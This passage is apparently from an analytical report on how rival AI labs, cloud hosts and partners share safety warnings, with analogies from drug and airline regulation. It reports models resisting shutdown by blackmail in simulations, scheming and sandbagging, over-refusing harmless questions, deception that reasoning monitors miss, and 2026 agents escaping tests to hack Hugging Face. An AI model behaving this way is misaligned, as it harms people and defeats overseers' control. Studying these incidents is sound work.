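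The September arrangement protects customers' privacy better, but it may make Anthropic more dependent on others to learn of attacks on its own model. If Amazon's reviewers find a new jailbreak in Fable 5.1, Anthropic needs enough detail to fix the model. Amazon did not say in its announcement what its reviewers will pass on. Under the new safeguards, a bank that receives an alert might deal with the account and tell nobody else. Anthropic can still see traffic on its own platform, including the separate Claude Platform on AWS, where it processes customers' data itself.

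*Change record* (2026), from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists a June amendment to Amazon's terms that lets Amazon tell Anthropic about metadata in requests from products such as Claude Code, so that Anthropic can see how people use them. It also reports that in September Amazon removed wording that had required customers' explicit consent before it sent their content to Anthropic to detect abuse. Amazon may have removed the wording because Fable 5.1 no longer required such transfers, but the summary does not confirm this.

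### What separates the host's own model team

Amazon's published safeguards mostly keep customers' data away from model makers. Each maker's models run in a dedicated account that the maker cannot enter, so OpenAI could not use the presence of its models on Bedrock to see requests to Claude. Amazon runs these accounts, so they do not keep Amazon itself out.

Amazon promises not to train models on customers' prompts and answers, which rules out one way Nova could benefit from Claude. The service terms also forbid customers to extract a model's weights or reproduce its training data, but any equivalent restriction on Amazon would have to be in its confidential contract with Anthropic. The announcement for Fable 5.1 refers only to review by "Amazon personnel", so it is unclear whether the reviewers work separately from the people who build Nova.

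The FTC found that one cloud company planned to train its own models on a partner's outputs, so labs have grounds for concern. But this finding is about the use of a lab's technology, not its safety information. None of these documents shows a host using a misuse report to improve its own model, or a lab withholding a warning because it feared the host would do so.

### Why Google and OpenAI moved away from Scale AI

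Labs have left a supplier, Scale AI, after it became too close to a rival. Scale hires people to write, label and check training data for AI models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's work on advanced AI.

Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end most of the relationship. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. Microsoft and xAI were also reported to be pulling back. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, but it had started months earlier, so Meta's investment cannot be the whole explanation.

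Google had good reason to worry even if Scale never handed over a file. Customers often sent Scale unreleased models and instructions for improving them. Scale's managers could guess what a lab was trying to improve next from its requests, such as one for thousands of difficult physics problems. Wang would also take whatever he remembered about his former customers to Meta. Scale insisted that it remained independent and would protect customers' data, but Business Insider soon reported that it had kept confidential documents from several customers' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open.

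The case is fairly strong evidence that labs will give up a useful supplier to protect their research plans, but much weaker evidence about the effect on safety. Scale also red-teamed models and ran a laboratory for safety evaluations, so its testers could have noticed the same weakness in several companies' models. A lab that left would have lost that source of warnings, but it is not known whether any lab missed a warning as a result.

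In the largest deals of 2026, by contrast, labs worked with partners despite their ties to rivals. Anthropic kept Amazon as a major partner after Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI, and it rented computing power from SpaceX even though SpaceX owned xAI. Labs can replace a data-labelling company fairly easily because several others offer the same service, but few companies can supply computing power on the scale that Anthropic needs. A lab that depends too heavily on its host to leave can still protect itself by telling the host less, and outsiders would find that much harder to notice than a cancelled contract.

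## What do rival labs tell each other directly, and what do they keep back?

Even when a lab distrusts the cloud host it sells a model through, both have a reason to protect that product. OpenAI and Anthropic share no such product, but in the summer of 2025 they tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour, and both published their findings on August 27.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

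OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models with tests developed for their own. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The labs wanted to find blind spots in their own testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. In remarks quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic explained that no single team can explore all the possible scenarios.

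Neither lab had to explain how it built its models. OpenAI reached Claude through the public API, which customers use to connect their software to a model, and the tests on both sides covered only models that were already released. Both labs relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Each lab therefore let a competitor see how its models behaved with fewer safeguards and publish the worst examples.

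Anthropic had AI agents based on Claude hold long conversations with OpenAI's models, running 50 such investigations of each model with about 100 turns in each. It also built fictional situations in which a model could choose to do harm. The most worrying result in learn-anthropic.pages.dev's summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often when the user did little more than ask.

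OpenAI tested Claude's resistance to jailbreaks, its factual accuracy and its tendency to scheme, which covers lying, cheating on a task and deliberately performing badly. In one scheming scenario, a model rewrites a program that measures its success rate, with information showing that its research funding depends on a low result. OpenAI's researchers checked whether the model would plant errors to lower the score. They ran each of 13 scheming scenarios 100 times.

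| Behaviour | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
| Agreeing with users' delusions | Anthropic | Most frequent in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | Every model tried it when given a clear opportunity and a strong motive |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
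| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for o3 and both Claude models |
| Answering factual questions without the web | OpenAI | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but invented more answers |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best; almost no difference between the two labs |

*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (Techzine, 2025) reported that none of the models appeared to be seriously misaligned. The results are a poor basis for ranking the labs, though. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the scenarios might have missed other weaknesses in Claude. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score much of its material, and some of its tests were poorly suited to OpenAI's reasoning models.

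OpenAI also found that its automatic grader had underrated its competitor's model. On one set of jailbreaks, Claude scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. Researchers read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to count a polite change of subject as a failure to refuse. OpenAI could have published the scores without mentioning this, and an outsider would have had trouble noticing the problem.

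### What each lab learned

OpenAI said that most of Anthropic's criticisms matched problems it was already working on, and that it had seen similar results internally about how strong its reasoning models were. The new material was mainly unusual situations, including conversations about spirituality, bizarre behaviour and cases where a model might report its employer's wrongdoing. OpenAI did not name any serious danger in its own models that it had learned of only from Anthropic.

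OpenAI's report gave Anthropic some specific findings to follow up, though Anthropic may have known some of them already. Both Claude models were more likely than o3 to answer a harmful request if the user rephrased it as a question about the past. In a test where a model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, so more reasoning did not always make Claude safer.

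OpenAI's researchers also compared the models' written reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, the plan usually appeared plainly in its reasoning, whereas Claude Opus 4's reasoning often lacked words associated with deception even when it deceived. A company that monitors models by reading their reasoning would need to know this, because a monitor that works on o3 could miss the same behaviour in Claude. This difference is probably the exercise's best example of something a lab could learn only by examining a competitor's model beside its own.

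The findings came too late to affect the launch of any of the models. The labs ran the tests in June and July, after the tested models had been released, and published the results after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* notes that GPT-5 was not tested because OpenAI had not yet released it. Testing it would have been more useful for preventing harm, but would have shown Anthropic what its competitor was about to sell.

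### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

On August 1, between the joint tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. A different team at OpenAI had worked on the joint tests.

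OpenAI replied that comparing models was normal practice and helped to improve safety. According to The Decoder, it had compared Claude with its own models on coding and writing, and also on answers about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI therefore used the same access for both safety work and product development, and Anthropic could not easily allow one without the other.

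When Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, it promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic did not explain whether the restriction would affect that work. Voluntary access like this is fragile, since Anthropic could withdraw it on its own and also decide which tests counted as safety work.

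The two labs do not appear to have published a second round of mutual tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the 2025 exercise as a pilot, which suggests they had considered repeating it. Both have since published tests of competitors' models without a matching report from the other. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that o3, o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all sometimes withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in simulations. Researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, contributed to the paper.

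One-sided tests are easier to arrange because they need no agreement between the labs. They also reach every lab at once. But a tester without special access has to work around a rival's filters and may not learn how the model would behave if someone got past them.

### Who told whom after AI agents broke out of tests

The 2025 exercise dealt with simulated harm, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into a real company, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by July 16, before it learned that OpenAI's models were behind it, according to *Anthropic Urges AI Safety Standards After OpenAI Models Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the personal website jitendra.co. On that account, Hugging Face found the attack before anyone at OpenAI warned it.

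OpenAI told the public later in July. On August 26 it acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. Agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had contained the attack, according to an OpenAI account that thezvi quotes in *AI #195*. OpenAI evidently still did not have all its agents under control.

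Outside testers found other incidents. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 during tests of OpenAI's models, and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. A day later, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about a separate case. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30. By September 9 it had reported four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during tests, also because of a faulty set-up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) stresses that, unlike in OpenAI's case, the Claude models had not broken out of anything, since someone had accidentally connected them to the internet. CNN reported an incident involving a Meta model in August, and The Indian Express reported three involving Google's Gemini in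 September.

The order of these disclosures suggests that one lab's openness can prompt others to disclose too. OpenAI's announcement gave competitors a reason to search their own records for similar failures. It also made admitting them less risky, because customers had less reason to leave a lab for a competitor with the same problem. Outside testers may also have helped. Irregular has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could have checked one lab's tests after finding a fault in the other's, although it is not known whether it did.

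It is also not publicly known whether any lab privately warned a competitor before telling the public. The delay could have mattered, because a lab that heard in mid-July that agents were escaping from tests could have checked its own internet connections that day. Such a warning would have revealed nothing about how anyone trained a model.

The later reports offered explanations as well as admissions. METR, an outside investigator in OpenAI's case, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Other labs can use both findings to design safer tests.

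On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about cyberattacks. They warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for a wave of attacks by people using AI, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Competitors can easily issue such a general warning together because none of them has to name a flaw in a product. The warning may persuade a hospital to spend more on security, but it contains little that an engineer at another lab could use.

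### Flaws that AI finds in other companies' systems

AI models can also find weaknesses in software and mathematics that no lab owns. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The first partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all make competing models, but not OpenAI.

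Anthropic announced that partners would share information and best practices with each other as far as they were able, and that it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. This left the partners a lot of discretion, because the announcement did not require them to tell each other about every flaw. Their contracts are confidential and could contain stricter duties. A partner also has a good reason to delay telling the others about a flaw in its own product until it has fixed it.

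Anthropic published some findings in detail. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), posted on July 28, described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time, so other researchers could study them without putting anyone in immediate danger.

Anthropic and OpenAI were far more guarded about a discovery they announced on December 5. In a joint statement published by Anthropic, they said that researchers at each lab, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards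 designed to withstand quantum computers.

| Information | Who received it |
|---|---|
| That weaknesses exist, and that the newer standards avoid them | Everyone |
| The findings themselves | The US government; the labs restrict other access |
| The affected algorithms | Not named in public |
| The methods and exact dates of discovery | Withheld from the public |

*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) describe the restrictions on access. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) confirms that the labs will not publish their methods. According to The Record, the US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid. The US therefore shared at least some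 of the information with Britain, while the public had only a general warning.

It is less clear how much the labs told each other. They agreed on the wording of a statement, but could have done so without exchanging methods. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), the New York Times reported that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of protecting data, in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. The report relies on unnamed sources.

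"Reproduced" could mean that OpenAI knew what Anthropic had found, or only that it reached a similar result later. The difference matters because a capable lab can work out where to look just from knowing that a weakness exists. Even the short public statement therefore carries some risk, because hostile governments and criminals with strong models can learn from it that a search is worth their time.

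Secrecy also left users unable to check which of two official descriptions fitted their own systems. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets for a week before the government and the labs coordinated their messages.

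The labs could withhold so much because people can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works. A bank can remove the weakness by moving to the newer standards, even if it hasn't seen the mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI are also moving to those standards, and have brought the move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Jailbreaks are different because an engineer usually needs to see one to block it.

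### Research that labs delay or do not publish

Before 2023, leading labs learned about each other's work largely from published papers. Google DeepMind has since made publishing harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing.

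Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could use or results that made its Gemini models look bad. A current employee said DeepMind had stopped research showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than rival models, especially GPT-4. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like hostile retaliation.

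A person close to DeepMind denied that the lab blocked papers about security vulnerabilities, and said that its researchers routinely published such work after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw. In one example from 2023, researchers from DeepMind and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

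That case is one of the clearest direct warnings between rival labs. Google had little to lose by giving it, since the flaw was in a competitor's public product and the researchers could still claim credit for a paper. Even if DeepMind blocked publication of the later ChatGPT paper, it could have sent OpenAI the details privately. OpenAI could then have fixed the flaw, but other labs would not have learned to look for it in their own models. It is unclear from the Financial Times account what happened.

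Labs also hide much of what their models write while reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. In May 2025 Google replaced the full reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries. The same month, Anthropic began summarising the longer reasoning of its Claude 4 models, but said developers who needed the full text could ask its sales staff for access.

One of OpenAI's reasons was competition, since a rival could train its own model on the reasoning and copy an ability that had been expensive to develop. The other was that OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to look acceptable, so the unedited text might contain things it would not want users to see.

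These reasons conflict with the needs of outside testers. OpenAI needed access to both models' reasoning to compare how o3 and Opus 4 wrote about deception, and an ordinary customer could not have repeated the comparison on o3. A summary of the reasoning may leave out the sentence that shows a model planning to deceive, particularly if another model writes the summary. Giving a few trusted testers access to the full text would reduce the problem without releasing it to every competitor.

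Labs keep other safety evidence internal because it comes from users' private conversations. A lab can examine how its models behave across a huge number of these conversations, while governments and independent researchers mostly have to rely on invented prompts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), writing for OpenAI, explored whether public conversations could serve as a substitute, to help outsiders evaluate models without access to the private evidence.

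Like the crash records of self-driving car companies, this evidence has commercial value, but it also contains customers' private conversations. Privacy is a good reason to withhold those conversations but a weaker reason to withhold how often a certain failure occurs, because a lab can publish a rate without exposing anyone.

### How researchers have scored information sharing

Two studies have tried to grade companies on how much they share. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that made promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. One promise was to work toward sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

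The researchers turned all the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, four of them about information sharing. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers, working separately, scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

All 16 companies had joined a forum for exchanging information. Nine got credit for sharing information with other companies, and seven for belonging to a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

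These figures probably overstate how much companies told each other. Amazon, for example, earned its point for sharing with other companies because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Wang and colleagues did not require evidence that Amazon had sent or received a specific warning. The scores could also miss real exchanges, since a company that privately warned a competitor might never disclose it.

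*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Under the criterion for sharing information with other companies and governments, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90%. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less. Companies scored well if they promised to give specific information to named recipients, and badly if they only said they "may" share something.

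Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard, and to share with bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum signs that a model could help with weapons of mass destruction. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it had weakened its policy to "may notify".

The studies disagree sharply about OpenAI:

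| Company | White House promises: points for information sharing | Safety policy: score for information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 of 4 | 90% |
| Amazon | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 3 of 4 | 50% |
| OpenAI | 4 of 4 | 10% |

The researchers rated OpenAI well for its agreements and memberships, but poorly on whether its safety policy made a firm promise. OpenAI has shared a good deal. It let Anthropic publish criticism of its models, and it says it has worked with US and British government testers to find and quickly fix weaknesses in its products. But it did all this voluntarily, and its policy would not have prevented it from changing its mind.

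Stelling and colleagues graded only the companies' policies, so the scores don't measure whether a company keeps its promises or how much it shares. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its policy, so G42's high score warrants caution. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that they had graded, and the score may not apply to the new one. Neither study measured how many warnings companies sent, how quickly they sent them or whether the recipients acted on them.

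### Why labs keep quiet

Labs and their employees give several reasons for silence, and the evidence for them varies.

| Reason | Best supporting case | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Hidden reasoning and DeepMind's delay for strategic papers | Strong; OpenAI itself cited competitive advantage |
| Information hazards | The December 2026 cryptography findings | Strong; Anthropic published less dangerous findings in detail |
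| Reputation | The reported block on research critical of Gemini | Moderate; it relies on unnamed employees |
| Liability | Vague plans for containing escaped AI | Weak to moderate; mostly a lawyer's explanation |
| Law and duties to others | Limits on passing on customers' or governments' information | Plausible, but no known case of a blocked warning |

Trade secrets and information hazards are easy to confuse, because a lab can cite security as its reason for withholding either. Looking at who receives the information helps to tell them apart. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their cryptographic methods from the public but reported the weaknesses to a government that could organise a response, as a company worried about harm should. If a lab called a jailbreak too dangerous to publish and also kept it from other companies whose models were vulnerable to it, the danger would be a poor reason for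 not telling those companies.

The argument that labs withhold information for fear of liability is based on what they avoid promising. Guidelight AI Standards graded five labs on their published plans for containing an AI that escapes, and the best, OpenAI, got three out of five, according to a news summary by the design company ZURB. The summary also cites a lawyer who told TechCrunch that a company that breaks a specific promise can face a claim of deceptive marketing. That risk gives labs a reason to be vague about their plans, but it doesn't explain why a lab would fail to tell a rival about a flaw it has already found.

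Admitting an incident can bring legal trouble too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret once Hugging Face had noticed it. But a lab whose agents broke into a company undetected might now see a stronger reason to keep quiet.

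Concern for reputation seems to affect research more than it affected the joint tests. DeepMind reportedly blocked a paper that made Gemini look less safe than its rivals, while OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let a competitor publish unflattering results. In the joint tests, both labs took the same risk at the same time, and each could present its participation as a sign of responsibility. A lab acting alone has neither advantage when it publishes bad news about its own model.

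The effect of legal limits is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues note that companies may lack the authority to publish information they have shared with governments or other companies. Customer contracts can also limit sharing, as when their terms stopped Amazon from sending model makers the text of a jailbreak that a customer had typed. There is no known case of a lab that wanted to send a warning but was stopped by these limits, though such a case would leave little public evidence.

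### Which information moves between rivals

Rival labs share information most readily about models that are already on sale. Anyone can test those models, so a lab that reports a flaw in one reveals little that a competitor could not discover. ChatGPT was already on sale when DeepMind researchers warned OpenAI about it, and so were the models that OpenAI and Anthropic used in their joint tests. Labs also cooperate against outsiders who threaten them all. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about attempts to copy their models.

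Labs share information about incidents less reliably. They disclosed a great deal in the summer of 2026, but in the Hugging Face case the victim had already detected the attack, and in other cases an outside tester had. Nobody can count the incidents that went unnoticed outside a lab. Labs report dangerous discoveries, such as the weaknesses in cryptography, to governments first, and competitors may learn only that something was found.

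Labs seldom give competitors safety results for unreleased models, since those results would also reveal how capable the models are. Google, Microsoft and Amazon got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, but all three are also Anthropic's commercial partners, and the programme was meant to help them find software flaws, not to compare models.

Labs are most secretive about what causes their models to behave badly. OpenAI and Anthropic told each other and the public that their models would help with dangerous requests or blackmail a user in a simulation. They did not have to explain which part of the training had produced this behaviour. A competitor can use such a report to test its own model for the same faults, but it may have to work out the cause of any it finds itself.

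## Which contract terms and legal duties make a partner pass on a warning?

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models voluntarily. A contract can make such testing a duty, but the terms Microsoft and OpenAI have published include no duty to warn, and most AI contracts are confidential. Two older industries offer better evidence, because their regulators impose safety duties on partners even when they compete. Drug companies that sell the same medicine have to exchange reports of side effects, and airlines have to check a foreign partner's safety before selling seats on its flights.

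### Drug companies that sell the same medicine

A drug company often licenses a medicine to another company or markets it jointly with one. The two companies may sell the same drug in the same country under different brand names. If a patient falls ill after taking it, the doctor might tell either company, but both need the report to judge whether the drug is safe.

The law sets deadlines for telling the authorities about side effects, which the EU's medicines agency, EMA, lists in *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025). A company with permission to sell a medicine has 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect and 90 days to report a less serious one. In clinical trials, the deadline is seven days if an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening. Under a guideline that EMA has since updated, the reporting period starts as soon as anyone working for the company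 learns of the case, including a sales representative or a contractor.

A company can't meet these deadlines if its partner holds back a report. The guideline therefore calls for detailed agreements that specify how and how quickly partners exchange safety information, and which of them reports to the authorities. According to *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023), from the trade association Medicines for Europe, this applies to any partnership that directly or indirectly affects how a company monitors its medicines. Its examples of commercial arrangements include licensing and joint marketing.

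Singer, Pileggi and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmacovigilance Agreements*, surveyed 378 of these agreements from 18 drug companies. For fatal or life-threatening reactions in clinical trials, 79% of the agreements that covered them gave a partner four or five days to pass on the report. This leaves the recipient two or three of the seven days the law allows. For other serious reactions in trials, about 70% gave the partner eight to ten of the 15 days the law allows.

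Deadlines varied much more for medicines already on sale. Common ones ranged from one to 30 days for serious cases and from one to 60 days for the rest. A distributor with no reporting duty of its own often gets a short deadline, because its partner still has to process the case. Companies also disagree about the rules. In Japan, for example, the count can restart when the Japanese partner receives a report, while other countries count from the day the first partner learned of the case. The survey didn't cover whether companies met the deadlines they agreed to.

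Britain's medicines regulator, MHRA (2018), said that most contractors complied with the rules, but that inspectors had found some cases where the work fell short of the agreement. It also warned that companies' written agreements sometimes lacked the terms needed to manage the work. In the year to March 2014, MHRA inspectors recorded 192 major failings in 56 inspections, and contracts were one of the problem areas. In September 2025, EMA began sending companies monthly lists of their late reports, starting with the 20 companies that submit the most.

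FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc. MARCS-CMS 717576* (2026), a warning letter to the maker of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, describes how safety reports were discarded or delayed. Novo Nordisk's written procedures let staff and contractors discard a case if the person reporting it thought the drug was not to blame. They used this rule to discard the case of a patient disabled by a stroke. Call-centre contractors rejected other cases for lacking details that identified the patient, although FDA inspectors found those details in the original records. A report of suicidal thoughts waited seven weeks for a medical review. The contractors were not Novo Nordisk's rivals, so bad definitions and slow processing can stop people from meeting a duty to report even when nobody has a competitive reason to keep quiet.

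Companies have also withheld warnings deliberately. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* reports that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs. None of this evidence compares similar partnerships with and without exchange agreements, so it can't show how much harm the agreements prevent.

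Before AI companies could divide up a legal reporting deadline as drug companies do, they would need such a deadline and an agreement on what to report. Under Novo Nordisk's procedures, a case needed four things to be reportable quickly, namely someone who reported it, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. There is no equally simple test for a jailbreak. A jailbreak report may also help a competitor and give a criminal a method of attack, risks that are small or absent with a side-effect report. Four days is also a long time when attackers can share a working jailbreak online in minutes.

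### Airlines that sell seats on each other's flights

In a code-share, an airline sells tickets under its own flight number for a plane that another airline flies. In 1998 Swissair Flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board, including 53 Americans. Swissair was a partner of the American airline Delta. The US government had relied on a foreign airline's home country to supervise the airline's safety, but in 2000 it began requiring American airlines to audit their foreign partners.

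Airlines must still audit their code-share partners. The US Department of Transportation's *Code Sharing* rules require the American airline to audit its partner and submit the results to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before the shared flights begin. The UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.115 Code-share agreements* requires an airline to verify that a foreign partner meets international standards before signing, and to keep monitoring the partner afterwards. EASA's *FAQ n.19539* describes the same two requirements in the EU and allows an outside auditor to do the work. Under the UK CAA's *AMC2 ORO.AOC.115(b) Code-share agreements*, an airline that uses an outside auditor remains responsible, and the regulator can ask for the auditor's full report.

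The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the American programme in *Oversight of Foreign Code-Share Safety Program Should Be Strengthened* (2005). From a sample of 149 audit reports that the FAA had reviewed since 2000, it estimated that 75% of all the audits had found at least one failure to meet international standards, with 2,047 failures in total, mostly in flight operations and maintenance. Airlines were therefore willing to record faults in partners that brought them revenue. Airline officials told the GAO that they kept their safety and marketing departments separate so that sales staff could not influence an audit. Some safety officials did not know the financial terms of the partnership.

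The airlines were less careful about documenting that the faults had been fixed. For 68% of the findings, GAO could not find complete records of what the partner had done, who had accepted the correction and when. One partner had dozens of faults, many of which remained at the next audit two years later. The FAA did not object to that partnership. It relied on a signed statement from the American airline's safety director and had never defined which faults were critical enough to require immediate correction.

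GAO also found that one airline had hired a contractor that reported no faults in more than half of its audits, compared with an estimated 25% of all audits. The FAA had doubts about these results but accepted them.

One airline official said foreign airlines had rewritten manuals and reorganised their safety programmes to win American partners. That suggests the audits had some effect, although GAO did not compare accident rates. Between 2000 and 2004, the government did not suspend any partnership over a known safety problem, but airlines sometimes dropped a planned partnership because they expected the FAA to object.

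Airlines may also share audits of themselves. Mark Lennon of British Airways told Flight Safety Foundation (2010) that his airline would show a prospective partner the British regulator's reports on British Airways, but that some other airlines "may be inhibited from doing so".

A cloud host could inspect a lab's safety work in the same way, but it would have far fewer standards to judge the work against. International aviation standards cover everything from pilots' rest to the calibration of tools, and AI has no equivalent. An audit every two years would also miss most of a lab's models, since labs release new ones every few months. An American airline can usually refuse a risky partner and lose only some routes, but Anthropic depends on Amazon for computing power and could hardly threaten to leave over a bad audit.

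### Nine terms for an AI partnership

**A duty to notify** sets out which dangers a company must report, to whom and how quickly. It discourages waiting by making silence a breach of contract. In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to warn a rival, a full warning would have cost the lab $5 million more than it gained. To make the warning worthwhile, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $10 million if the other company had a 50% chance of discovering it, or $50 million if the chance were only 10%. The duty can fail, as it did at Novo Nordisk, when a narrow definition lets staff decide that a case doesn't count. A sensible version would require a short first notice within a day of any employee or contractor noticing the danger, and the details later.

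**A safety exception to confidentiality** lets a company share otherwise secret information when someone needs it to prevent serious harm. It addresses the fear of being sued for a helpful disclosure. The exception should name the permitted recipients, such as the partner, the authorities and other labs whose models have the same flaw, because a cautious lawyer may still block the message if the wording is vague. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so it does little without a duty to notify. A host also can't waive its customers' rights in a contract with a lab, so it would need matching terms in its customer contracts before it could share a customer's prompt.

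**A ban on other uses** forbids the recipient to use a warning to improve its own products or win customers. This lowers C, the inequality's term for the cost of what the message reveals. But engineers can't forget what they have read, and the sender would struggle to prove that a better competing model came from its report. A complete ban would also be dangerous, because if a lab tells Amazon about a jailbreak that also works on Nova, Amazon should be free to fix Nova. The contract could permit that repair but forbid Amazon to train on the lab's examples for any other purpose.

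**A separate team** that receives the warnings makes such a ban more credible. Airlines already separate safety from marketing in this way. For an AI host, the important division is between the people who protect the lab's model and those who build the host's own. This separation could keep a warning from engineers who need it, so the team should have the authority to order a fix without fully explaining why.

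**Redaction rules** set out in advance which trade secrets and information hazards a sender may leave out, so that people don't have to negotiate this during an emergency. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes such rules for government AI safety institutes. The institutes would consider whether the information is proprietary and whether a leak would help someone build or misuse a more capable model. They would freely share testing standards and definitions of an incident, decide case by case about detailed test methods, and normally withhold test results from unreleased models.

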